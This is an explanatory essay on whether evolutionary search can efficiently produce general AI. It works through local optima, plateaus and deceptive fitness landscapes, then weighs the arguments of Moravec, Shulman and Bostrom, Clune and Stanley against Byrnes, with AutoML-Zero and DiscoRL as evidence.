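# Can evolutionary search design general intelligence efficiently if it stalls in local optima?

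## Evolutionary search, fitness landscapes and getting stuck

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that imitate natural selection. A program copies candidate solutions with random changes, scores the copies, and makes the next round of copies from the better ones. Engineers and scientists use these methods on many practical problems. Some researchers propose using them to build general AI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people, or more so, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Natural evolution is a precedent, since it produced human intelligence without anyone designing it.

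Evolutionary search has a more modest record on computers. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), who are enthusiasts for the idea, concede in *Open-endedness* that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days and then either settle on a solution or get stuck. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for general AI, partly because "stuck" covers several different situations. A very small example can show the differences.

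### The loop, on a string of bits

The simplest evolutionary algorithm that theorists study keeps one candidate at a time. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, 2018) describes a version in which the candidate is a string of n bits, random at the start. The program copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with a small probability, usually 1/n, so that one bit changes on average. It replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well, and otherwise discards the copy. It then repeats these steps.

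The scoring rule is called the fitness function, and the step that makes new candidates from old ones is called the variation operator. Most practical algorithms follow the same cycle but keep a population of candidates, and many also use recombination, which combines parts of two parents.

In the test problem that theorists call OneMax, a string's score is the number of ones it contains. The string 01101001 scores 4. A copy with its fourth bit flipped, 01111001, scores 5 and takes over. If the second bit of the next copy flips to 0, that copy scores 4 and disappears.

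The loop finds the all-ones string quickly using only scores, without access to the answer. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, but a formula that Weise, Wu and colleagues (2020) reproduce in *Frequency Fitness Assignment* implies that the loop needs only about 1,070 copies on average. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short proof of why the search is quick. If s of the n bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.72. For a 100-bit string, this minimum is about 18% per copy with 50 wrong bits and about one in 270 with one wrong bit. Progress slows towards the end, but flipping any wrong bit always improves the score, and correcting one bit never makes another correction less useful.

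### Changing the score

A fitness landscape, an idea from biology, is the set of all candidates, their scores, and the links between candidates that are one step of variation apart. For bit strings, the links usually join strings that differ in one position, which makes OneMax a single smooth hill. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of the theory by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to Sewall Wright in 1932, along with the worry that a population on a rugged landscape may get trapped on a low peak.

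A small change to the score produces Wright's trap. The score still counts the ones in a 100-bit string, except that strings with 98 or 99 ones now score close to zero. The loop climbs easily to 97 ones. Flipping one of the three remaining zeros then drops the score close to zero, and flipping a one lowers it to 96. The string is a local optimum because no single flip improves it, even though the all-ones string still scores higher. The low-scoring strings between the two form a fitness valley. To cross it, the loop has to flip all three zeros in the same copy and change nothing else, which happens about once in 2.65 million copies.

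Whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on the variation operator. If a single step flipped three bits, the string with 97 ones would be one step from the global optimum. Srivastava and colleagues describe something similar in genetics, where allowing more variants at each position of a gene can open a path around a fitness valley where none seemed to exist.

The interference between mutations that can produce valleys occurs in real genes as well as in toy scores. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Daniel Weinreich's group built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a gene that gives the bacterium *E. coli* resistance to an antibiotic. Together the five mutations make a highly efficient resistance enzyme. They can accumulate in 120 different orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them.

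Suppose instead that strings with 98 or 99 ones score the same as strings with 97. A plateau then replaces the valley. Scores there are equal, so selection gives no direction, and the loop wanders at random until it reaches the top. A leading-order formula from Antipov and Doerr's *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus* (2018) puts the time this takes at roughly 270,000 copies. That is about a tenth of the number needed to cross the valley and some 250 times the number needed to climb the plain hill.

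A score can also lead the search away from the best solution, which is called deception. *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* gives a four-bit example, the trap function. The best string, 1111, scores 4, but 0000 scores 3 and small steps towards it earn rewards. On a 100-bit version, a typical run ends with all zeros, and the only improvement left is to flip every bit at once. The chance of that is one in 10²⁰⁰ per copy.

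Ambitious goals may produce such a score by accident, because the things that lead to a success often look nothing like it. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took their evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One line of descent reached a convincing skull in 74 generations, through images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Each was a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate from which a later success descends. Woolley and Stanley then made six Picbreeder images into explicit targets and ran the same algorithm with a score for closeness to the target. It failed to reach the more complex images, and it reached the simpler ones only with encodings that were larger than necessary. The algorithm had already produced all six under human selection,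 so a lack of power in the algorithm cannot explain the failure. Woolley and Stanley attributed it to the objective, although the experiment also replaced human judgement with an automatic score.

### Four causes of stasis

Stasis is a long period without improvement or innovation, whatever its cause. At least four different things can keep the best score flat or nearly flat, so a flat score alone does not show that the search is stuck in a local optimum.

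The familiar way for evolutionary search to get stuck is at a true local optimum. Candidates that leave the peak do worse and die out, so the population stays there until a rare mutant crosses the valley. A deceptive landscape, where fitness gains lead away from the highest peak, usually also leaves the population on a local optimum far from the best one.

The score also stays flat on a plateau, but the candidates keep changing. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) used mathematical analysis and simulation to compare escaping a plateau with escaping a local optimum by crossing a valley of lower fitness. A population on a plateau drifts through many equally good variants until one has a better neighbour, and they found this escape to be orders of magnitude faster than crossing a valley. Tracking whether the candidates are still changing, as well as their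 scores, can therefore help distinguish a plateau from a local optimum.

A climb can also be extremely slow without getting stuck. Landscapes called long paths disproved theorists' long-held belief that a landscape with no local optima must be easy, as *Optimizing Monotone Functions Can Be Difficult* (2010) recounts. In these landscapes, a path winds through the space of strings to the top, and fitness rises at every step. *On the Effect of Connectedness for Biobjective Multiple and Long Path Problems* (2012) gives the path's length, which slightly more than doubles with every two extra bits in the simplest useful version. At 101 bits, the path has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps. A program that flips one bit at a time and always moves to the best neighbour must go through every step, which would take over a century at a million steps a second.

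Flipping two bits together opens shortcuts in that version, but other versions require flipping more bits at once. On those, the one-candidate loop almost certainly fails to finish within 2 to the power √n copies, which is about 10³⁰ for 10,000 bits. Nobody knows how often real problems look like this. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from such constructions, partly because nobody has established whether natural landscapes have this shape.

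The remaining cause lies outside the search, in an environment that never changes and has no unsolved problems, which leaves selection nothing to work on. Once the OneMax loop has found the all-ones string, it can run forever without further progress because the task is complete. Stanley and colleagues describe a version of this in systems designed for endless invention, which eventually run out of new things to find in their search space. In discussing how to measure innovation, they also observe that a bicycle's gears look like an innovation only if the world has hills and somebody cares about climbing them. Selection depends on its surroundings in a similar way. The evidence that an exhausted environment halts real systems is thinner than the evidence for the other three causes, because it is hard to show that nothing new is left to find rather than that the search has missed something.

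The distinctions matter because a remedy for one cause of stalling can be useless or harmful for another. Raising the mutation rate from one flip per copy to three cuts the expected wait in the valley example from 2.65 million copies to about 710,000. On the plateau, by Antipov and Doerr's formula, no mutation operator that treats all bits alike could speed up the search by more than a factor of about 1.6. According to the theory that Srivastava and colleagues review, recombination helps a population climb towards a nearby peak, but then helps to hold it there by breaking up the rare combinations that might have escaped.

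Weise and colleagues tested a more radical method, which favours candidates whose scores have been rare so far, whether or not those scores are good. On a trap function of s bits, the ordinary loop's expected time grows like s to the power s, while the measured time with this method grew roughly as s² ln s. On OneMax, the method made the search slower by a factor that grew in proportion to the length of the string. It also needs a small number of possible scores. If every candidate has a different score, the search becomes close to a random walk, which would be a serious limitation in a search for anything as complicated as general AI. None of these methods helps when the environment has no new problems left, so somebody then has to change the environment or let it change along with the candidates.

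That last thought is one motive for open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast it with directed search, in which a program optimises for an outcome someone has specified. Their model is biological evolution, where organisms only had to survive and reproduce, and intelligence was one of many products. A local optimum is a problem when a search is aimed at one particular summit, but an open-ended search can count a sideways move as progress. It can still stop producing anything new.

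### What evolves

"Evolving general AI" can mean three things, and stalling in local optima is a more serious problem for some of them than for others. The outer algorithm is the search process, and the inner algorithm is the program or trained system that the search finds.

Evolutionary search can aim to produce a finished agent. Neuroevolution, for instance, evolves the structure and connection strengths of a neural network until the network can steer a robot or play a game. Everything the agent knows must come from variation and selection, so producing an agent with human-level knowledge would take an enormous number of successful steps, and the search could stall at any of them.

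The search may instead aim at a learning algorithm, which would then acquire knowledge from experience. Ecoffet and colleagues point to automated searches for network architectures and for systems that learn how to learn. They also point to the hope of extending such searches to AI research as a whole, which Jeff Clune set out as a research programme in 2019. Human evolution fits this description fairly well, since people are born with the capacity to learn chemistry but no knowledge of it. A learning algorithm can be far smaller than a finished mind, so the search has less to find. Scoring is slow, however, because a learner has to be trained before it can be judged. If each score took one day of training, even the 1,070 copies in the OneMax example would take nearly three years to score one after another.

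Finally, the search may leave a trained model unchanged and evolve the code around it, including the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, and the program that checks its answers and decides what to try next. The search then starts with most of the competence already in place, and candidates often take little compute to test. But the fixed model may limit performance in ways that no surrounding code can overcome, and the search would then stall for a reason that has little to do with local optima. A success would also be weaker evidence that evolution can produce intelligence, because ordinary training had supplied most of it.

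### Two questions in one

Whether evolutionary search can design general AI efficiently depends on whether it can do so at all and on how much computation it needs. For bit strings, the first question is trivial. Mutation can in principle turn any string into any other, and Weise and colleagues cite a proof that the one-candidate loop finds the best string of s bits in an expected time of at most s to the power s, whatever the score. For 100 bits that bound is 10²⁰⁰ copies, which is far too many to be useful in practice. The first question is harder for general AI, because the candidates must include a general intelligence, the scoring must favour the steps that lead to it, and the environment must be rich enough to require it. Even if all that holds, the search still has to finish with a feasible amount of computation.

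Some researchers think evolutionary search can produce general AI, because natural evolution, an undirected process, has already produced something comparable and researchers can improve on its methods. Others expect people to design general AI directly, long before evolutionary search could reach it with a practical amount of computing. A more recent view is that evolutionary search becomes practical when a language model, a system trained to predict and write text and code, proposes the changes instead of random mutation.

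## The case that evolutionary search can produce general AI

The oldest argument for this view is that people have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to match its results in less time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that whenever nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He also took the octopus as a sign that intelligence is easier to construct than people assume. By his account, the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was something like a hydra, with only a primitive nerve net, yet an octopus was filmed working out how to uncork a sunken fishbowl and eating the lobster inside.

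Moravec theorized that evolution produced intelligence by building in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. For both nature and engineers, the effort needed to find the best combination of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts, and building in stages avoids most of that effort. If a design has twelve parts with ten options each, searching for all twelve together means a trillion combinations, while settling them three at a time means four searches of a thousand. However, this works only if each unfinished design is good enough to keep. If one scores worse than the design it came from, the search faces a fitness valley, a case Moravec did not discuss.

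Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI mainly on hardware, and thought faster machines might reach human equivalence by the 1980s. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes on a closely related paper, disagreed. The notes' file name contains the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. According to the notes, existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, while the computers of 1976 could already do it if someone programmed them well enough. The notes also remark that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution can reach only designs whose ancestors all survived, but a designer has no such restriction. So an evolved example shows that something is possible, but the easiest way to build it may be one that evolution could never have taken.

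In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI within centuries, and will do so unless a disaster or a decision not to try prevents it. He acknowledged that evolution might have needed supernatural help, an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or a great deal of luck, but he thought the argument made a reasonable initial case anyway. He did not offer it as a case for evolutionary search in particular, which was one of four routes he named, along with brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming. He thought only direct programming was unlikely to succeed.

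### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that are easy to run together. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is evidence that the problem is not too hard, whatever method people use. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, people get the same result by the same method, on sufficiently fast computers. Both begin with two premises:

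1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.

The argument from problem difficulty then adds the claims that anything that is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and that engineers will probably do anything that is not extremely difficult before too long. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead adds the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.

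Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise as well established. Local optima matter for the second. In their non-hard case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the hard case, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution produces such intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The fact that evolution produced humans makes the argument attractive, but it may not distinguish the two cases, because the inhabitants of that one planet would also find that evolution had produced them. Shulman and Bostrom look for other evidence in life's history and judge the support for the second premise to be moderate to strong, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

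The claim about engineers has a different weakness. Evolution gives no grounds for optimism about what engineers can do, and anyone who is optimistic enough for other reasons doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

Only the claim about hardware concerns evolutionary search specifically, and Shulman and Bostrom doubted it. They estimated that simply repeating natural evolution would remain infeasible even after another century of steady growth in computing power. The argument then depends on how much more efficient than nature an engineer could be. Much of natural selection acted on things an AI does not need, such as the chemistry of cells and the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also tended to select against intelligence because larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature.

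Shulman and Bostrom count local optima among these avoidable inefficiencies. An engineer could notice that a population was stuck and make the search explore more widely, or could provide a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Removing all the inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no good basis for choosing between those figures. They also did not show that anyone could construct such a series of tests. Some of the strongest supporters of the evolutionary route think selecting directly for intelligence would fail.

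### AI-generating algorithms

The most developed version of the optimistic view is the research programme in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). Clune proposed an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), an outer algorithm that learns how to produce general AI, including its building blocks. He contrasted this with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks one by one and somebody later combines them into a working mind. He listed nearly sixty candidate blocks, from attention mechanisms to planning algorithms, and called the list very partial. The notable attempts he knew of to combine blocks had joined roughly six to thirteen.

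Clune gave two main arguments for it. The first was the existence proof, which he put more strongly than Chalmers had. He argued that this is the only approach people can be certain works, because it already has. The second was a trend in machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed features by hand, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the whole system, which worked better. Clune expected that the machinery of machine learning would also come to be learned instead of designed by hand.

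The programme rests on three "pillars", each of which automates something that researchers usually do themselves.

- **Architectures.** An algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network. By 2019, such searches had already found networks that beat human designs on two standard image-recognition tests.
- **Learning algorithms.** The outer algorithm trains a system on many different tasks and rewards it for learning new ones quickly. One method looks for starting connection strengths from which a little ordinary training is enough for any of the tasks. Another trains a network with internal feedback until the network's own changing activity does the learning, with no change to its connections.
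- **Environments.** An algorithm invents the worlds and problems that the learner trains on, and the order in which it meets them.

Clune thought environments were the least studied pillar and probably the hardest. A fixed environment limits what a program can learn, so playing Go against itself will never teach it to drive or write poetry, however long it plays. His first attempt to generate environments was POET, a program that invents obstacle courses and trains agents to cross them.

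Clune thought an AI-GA would probably arrive before a manually built general AI, though he stated "high uncertainty" and said that either could come first. He expected manual systems to perform better in the near and middle term. One reason he favoured AI-GAs was that a small team could start work on one immediately, whereas combining the dozens or hundreds of blocks in a manual system might need something like the Apollo programme. He also relied on the "bitter lesson", an argument from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In Clune's summary, simple methods that can use massive amounts of computing power win in the long run. An AI-GA would need an extraordinary amount of computing power but could use all of it.

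The trend and the bitter lesson are good arguments for automating more of AI research, but weaker ones for evolution. In vision, people still designed the layout of the networks that replaced hand-designed features, and trained them by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. One very large network trained that way can also use as much computing power as anyone can supply. Sutton's lesson, as Clune reports it, favours whichever method turns computing power into ability most effectively, without identifying which method that is.

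Clune would accept much of this. He says AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", since the outer algorithm could use gradients or statistical optimisation instead. He also worried that the label would put off colleagues who had already dismissed evolutionary methods. His position is therefore broader than the claim that evolutionary search will produce general AI, and it may be too broad to be proved wrong. If the manual path needed only a few simple principles, with everything else learned, Clune would count that as closer to an AI-GA than to manual engineering. A large language model that acquired most of its abilities in training could arguably count as evidence for either side.

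### The argument against objectives

Clune accepts that searches get stuck but, like Stanley and Joel Lehman, mostly blames the objective. He borrows their example of trying to evolve human-level intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests and breeding from the best scorers. Every bacterium would get the same score, so the search would stay on an astronomically wide plateau until it produced something about as intelligent as a child.

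Clune considers deception the more serious problem. Stanley, in an interview on SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* (2022), imagined someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a mountain. The measurements improve all the way to the summit, but the climber is no closer to having a rocket. Clune draws examples from the history of technology. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

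Some proponents of evolutionary search would avoid local optima by giving up the fixed objective and collecting stepping stones, which are solutions that may lead to others later. Stanley and colleagues describe a search for fast walkers that happens to produce a precursor to wings. A conventional algorithm discards it because it does not increase speed. Novelty search, which selects only for behaviour unlike anything seen before, would keep it, and it might prove useful later. Clune also wants the process to keep generating new challenges, as nature did when gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs and cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them. He expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these challenges.

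The diagnosis is plausible, and the Picbreeder experiments support it on a small scale. The historical examples are weaker evidence, since Clune picked successes whose winding routes are visible in hindsight. People have also reached ambitious goals by aiming straight at them, as the Apollo programme did with a fixed objective and a deadline. Stanley's view allows for this, because he accepts objectives when the goal is realistic and the route is known, and large rockets already existed when Apollo began. Clune likewise thinks training towards a chosen task can be useful when the learner is already close to mastering it. The argument against objectives therefore gets weaker as AI systems improve and general AI gets closer.

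Even if general AI is still distant and aiming at it would trap a search, a search without that aim might never find it, because there are an enormous number of other interesting places to go. Clune himself points out that an open-ended algorithm could produce musical innovations forever and never produce general AI. Stanley conceded in the interview that following whatever seems interesting makes a person more likely to find something good, but cannot make any particular great achievement likely. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants general AI specifically.

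The argument that search without objectives will reach general intelligence depends on two premises: that objectives trap search, and that a process that keeps inventing varied challenges will eventually invent some that reward general intelligence. The evidence for the second premise is natural evolution, which is a single case and open to the doubt about luck raised earlier. Stanley and colleagues wrote cautiously in 2017 that open-endedness could be "a path to AI, or the path to AI". In 2022 Stanley thought there were good arguments that an open-ended algorithm was necessary for general AI, but said that nobody could prove it. Even if it is necessary, an open-ended search could still fail to produce general AI.

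A search that drops its objective also needs another way to decide which candidates and environments to keep, or it becomes random. Natural evolution has a demanding filter, since any lineage that cannot copy itself ends. Stanley compares an organism to a walking photocopier for this reason. Clune wrote that he did not know what the equivalent should be for a program that generates environments. The suggestion he found most promising was to keep an environment if agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than beginners do, and if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. That rule is still a score, though a less specific one than an IQ test, and a search could perhaps satisfy it indefinitely with small variations on the same few problems.

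Clune also conceded that natural evolution required "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he described the goal as an AI-GA that does not need a planet-sized computer. He predicted, without offering a calculation, that researchers would work out what environments contribute to the growth of intelligence, and that this would reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. He accepted that the shortage of computing power favours the manual path, which needs less of it, and left open whether enough would become available before that path succeeded.

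Clune published this in 2019 and Stanley gave his interview in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so neither was judging today's language models. Stanley had already co-invented ELM, a method in which a language model proposes the changes in an evolutionary search. He still thought that machine learning was making great progress at things people had already done, and that doing something new was a different problem. Language models weaken the bacteria example, because a search that starts from a system able to answer test questions gets informative scores from the beginning, although those scores may still be deceptive.

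## The case that people will design general AI directly

Engineers have often copied evolution's products without copying its method. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) expects them to do the same with general AI. He thinks an automated search would be slow and its product inefficient, so people who understand what they are building should succeed first. His argument does not involve local optima, so it applies even to a search that never gets stuck.

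### Three ingredients

Byrnes starts from a program that learns to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. The inner algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, and the outer algorithm edits it so that it plays better. Natural selection edited the brain's algorithm in a similar way, through the genome. Some people who work on AI safety expect general AI to arrive by the same route. He calls this the evolution analogy and gives it three ingredients:

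1. People write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm is the lead designer. It settles what the inner algorithm is and how it works, and people who look at the result cannot tell what it is doing.
3. The inner algorithm is the general AI by itself. It can answer a hard question without the outer algorithm running, just as a person can answer one without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

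He denies only that all three will occur together. He finds it quite plausible that the route to general AI will include an outer algorithm that only tunes settings in a program people wrote, such as the number of layers in a network. He also thinks a general AI will probably keep learning as it works, with the outer algorithm always running.

The definition covers more than evolutionary search, because Byrnes counts both gradient descent and evolution as outer algorithms. A success for gradient descent could therefore prove him wrong without being evidence that evolutionary search would work.

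He prefers a different analogy, in which the genome corresponds to source code:

| In people | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running an agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

The table omits evolution because programmers take its place. They need to design only the learning algorithm, and a training run corresponds to one person's upbringing rather than to millions of generations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has over 100 trillion connections. Byrnes infers from this that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. He later accepted that the number of connections is a poor measure of stored information, but thought the conclusion held even under very conservative assumptions.

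One commenter wanted to restore evolution as a top row, comparing genomes that compete over millions of generations to code libraries that compete over thousands of days in industry and academia. This describes AI research reasonably well. But people create the new variants for reasons, so the comparison does little to show that random variation would work.

### Reasons and replies

Moravec cited flight as evidence that people can match what evolution has made. Byrnes uses the same example to argue that they do so by designing things directly. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, built things and tested hypotheses, rather than using automated search to evolve body plans over many generations. Research on artificial photosynthesis follows the same pattern, using automated search only for narrow questions such as which molecule to put in a particular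 spot.

A commenter objected that machine learning differs from these fields because it already depends on enormous automated searches. The commenter wrote that trained systems had improved greatly, while the algorithms that train them had changed very little. Byrnes conceded that historical comparisons "only go so far". He added that training algorithms had changed in important ways too, and gave the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

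He also argued from the history of learning algorithms, writing that people had directly invented, understood and programmed every one his readers had heard of. He thought this was because automated design suits algorithms that take little computation to run but are very complicated. An image classifier, for example, can process thousands of pictures a second but has to capture such things as the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but work by simple principles, such as gradient descent or the assumption that things seen once will probably turn up again.

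Long training runs limit how much information an evolutionary search can gather. Byrnes guesses that an early general AI would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps over a year, to learn about the world from scratch. Programmers wouldn't wait decades while an outer algorithm made one edit after another. They would inspect each result, work out what went wrong and run small tests. He thinks the outer algorithm would receive only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings in a human design.

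Testing candidates in parallel would help somewhat. Picking the best of 1,000 gives at most about ten bits of information, so a search with one generation a month could collect up to 1,200 bits in a decade. Byrnes guessed in the comments that specifying the connections between regions of the neocortex might take hundreds or low thousands of bits. If these very rough numbers are right, a search this slow might find such a layout. Inventing the whole learning algorithm as well would presumably take many more bits, though nobody knows how many.

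In the most hostile comment, a reader accused Byrnes of attacking a straw man and ignoring the bitter lesson, Clune's AI-generating algorithms and AutoML-Zero, an evolutionary search for learning algorithms. The reader asked whether he would also dismiss population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. DeepMind had used it for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The reader also cited a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which evolutionary search seemed to have invented temporal-difference learning, a standard method of learning to predict future rewards.

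Byrnes replied that the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had found one formula, which he calculated contained at most 104 bits. Running the resulting algorithm would probably take thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a language for the formulas that could express existing algorithms, so he was not surprised that the search found one. A similar reply applies to population-based training, since the agents it copies still learn by methods that people designed.

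Byrnes interpreted Sutton's bitter lesson as advice to let programs learn facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, instead of writing them in by hand. He said that all of Sutton's positive examples are learning algorithms that people wrote. He is right about what the lesson has covered so far, but the same reasoning could apply to the learning algorithms themselves if searching for them took little enough compute. Clune was betting on that. Byrnes wrote that general AI might be only a few more such searches away, though he doubted it. He was more confident that no search would produce a general AI whose basic workings its programmers did not understand.

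He said his argument was weakest for the case where an outer algorithm could build an inner algorithm that starts out knowing a great deal and can keep adding to its knowledge on its own. He saw two obstacles. The more a system knows at the start, the less its training rewards it for learning. Researchers would also have to solve the central problem of general AI twice, once in the outer algorithm they wrote and again in an inner one that nobody understood.

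Commenters responded by pointing to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights (the strengths of its connections). Gradient descent had therefore found what looks like a learning algorithm. Byrnes was impressed but doubted that such a system could keep building new ideas on top of new ideas indefinitely, as a person does when learning linear algebra, unless its weights changed. One commenter suggested that it could write what it learned to an external memory. They did not settle the question. It matters because if a general AI can work with fixed weights, a training run could produce a finished one, much as the evolution analogy predicts.

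His last argument is that a general AI found by search would also run slowly. Two computers running different trained networks of the same design carry out almost the same low-level operations, because those operations hardly depend on what the networks have learned. If a trained network needs to sort a list, it has to do so with matrix multiplications, although the chip has much faster ways to sort. Byrnes expects this to slow an opaque general AI by orders of magnitude, in addition to the computation spent on finding it.

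A commenter expected the slowdown to be far less than tenfold for almost any algorithm that people care about, since researchers can choose a network design that suits the hardware and let the search learn to use it. Neither side had measurements. The same commenter agreed that automated searches for learning algorithms had made weak progress, but thought this meant the approach might need 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸. Needing 100,000 times more operations is far from showing that the approach cannot work. Byrnes acknowledged that a search over low-level code would avoid the speed penalty, but did not think such a search was feasible.

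### Learning algorithms that a search found

His historical claim was already open to challenge when he made it. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had searched for complete learning algorithms, written as short programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, another to make predictions and another to learn from the correct answers. The 65 available operations were roughly school-level mathematics, from addition to matrix multiplication, and included neither derivatives nor anything specific to machine learning.

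In the main experiments, the search began with empty programs. At each step it picked ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually with a mutation, and deleted the oldest program in the population. A mutation could insert or remove an instruction, change one of its inputs, or replace a whole part of the program with random instructions. These runs used 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, they processed roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates that the system did not score again.

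In 13 of 20 such runs, the winning program did better on new tasks than a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. Real and colleagues then tuned the best program and tested how well it could tell apart pairs of image categories. It was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. The search had found several techniques that researchers already knew, including adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from different moments in training.

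The search made progress even though good programs were rare. In a simplified version of the problem, only about one random program in ten million could match a standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random sampling did, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. Real and colleagues credit intermediate discoveries that later programs built on. Many mutations had no effect on what a program did, so parts of the landscape were plateaus. They kept these neutral variants because they might behave differently after a further mutation.

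One run also rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much each connection contributed to a network's error, but the researchers had given it much more help. They used a neural network to generate the answers, allowed only operations that appear in such a network and its training, and fixed the length of each part of the program. The part that makes predictions had three instructions, each chosen from three operations. In the main experiments, which allowed 58 operations for prediction and learning, the best program had a single matrix of weights and calculated its gradient correctly.

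Even there, the choice of programming language limited the search. The programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. They also could not express convolution, a basic technique in image recognition. Some evolved programs computed a setting from other quantities that happened to have the right value on the small training tasks. People had to find and rewrite those lines before tuning the programs for larger tasks.

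AutoML-Zero therefore disproves the literal claim that no search had ever found a learning algorithm. But it supports much of what Byrnes concluded from that claim, because a very large evolutionary search ended up only slightly ahead of a kind of network researchers had been training with backpropagation since the 1980s.

He also wrote that any automated searches that had designed learning algorithms from scratch had not produced state-of-the-art results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described the automated discovery of an entire update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. His objection no longer holds for the successor project, DiscoRL. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for the project's paper in *Nature*, describes a discovered rule that outperforms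 or rivals the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks.

A DiscoRL agent chooses actions and also makes extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its early outputs are useless. Many agents train in different environments under the same meta-network. The system calculates how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' performance, and adjusts the weights to improve it. Researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

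Oh and colleagues made one version, Disco57, with 57 Atari video games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its Atari score as 13.86, ahead of earlier human-designed rules. This score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player is conventionally 1. Because those games had shaped the rule, other games are a fairer test. Disco57 also did well on unfamiliar games, including NetHack, an intricate dungeon game. Disco103, a version made with 103 environments, did better still.

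Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. He also tested the rule in a much smaller set-up, with simple networks, a fraction of the usual training, and the games' memory contents as input instead of pictures. DQN, a human-designed algorithm published in 2015, scored higher than Disco103 on four of six tasks. This suggests that the discovered rule is not better in every setting, but it does not contradict the published scores, because the test conditions were far from the ones DiscoRL was made for.

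DiscoRL is strong evidence against the view that people must invent the best learning algorithms. People still designed the agents, the meta-network and the information it receives, but they did not write the learning rule itself. Oh and colleagues had to study the rule afterwards to find out what its predictions meant, and found that some anticipate large rewards.

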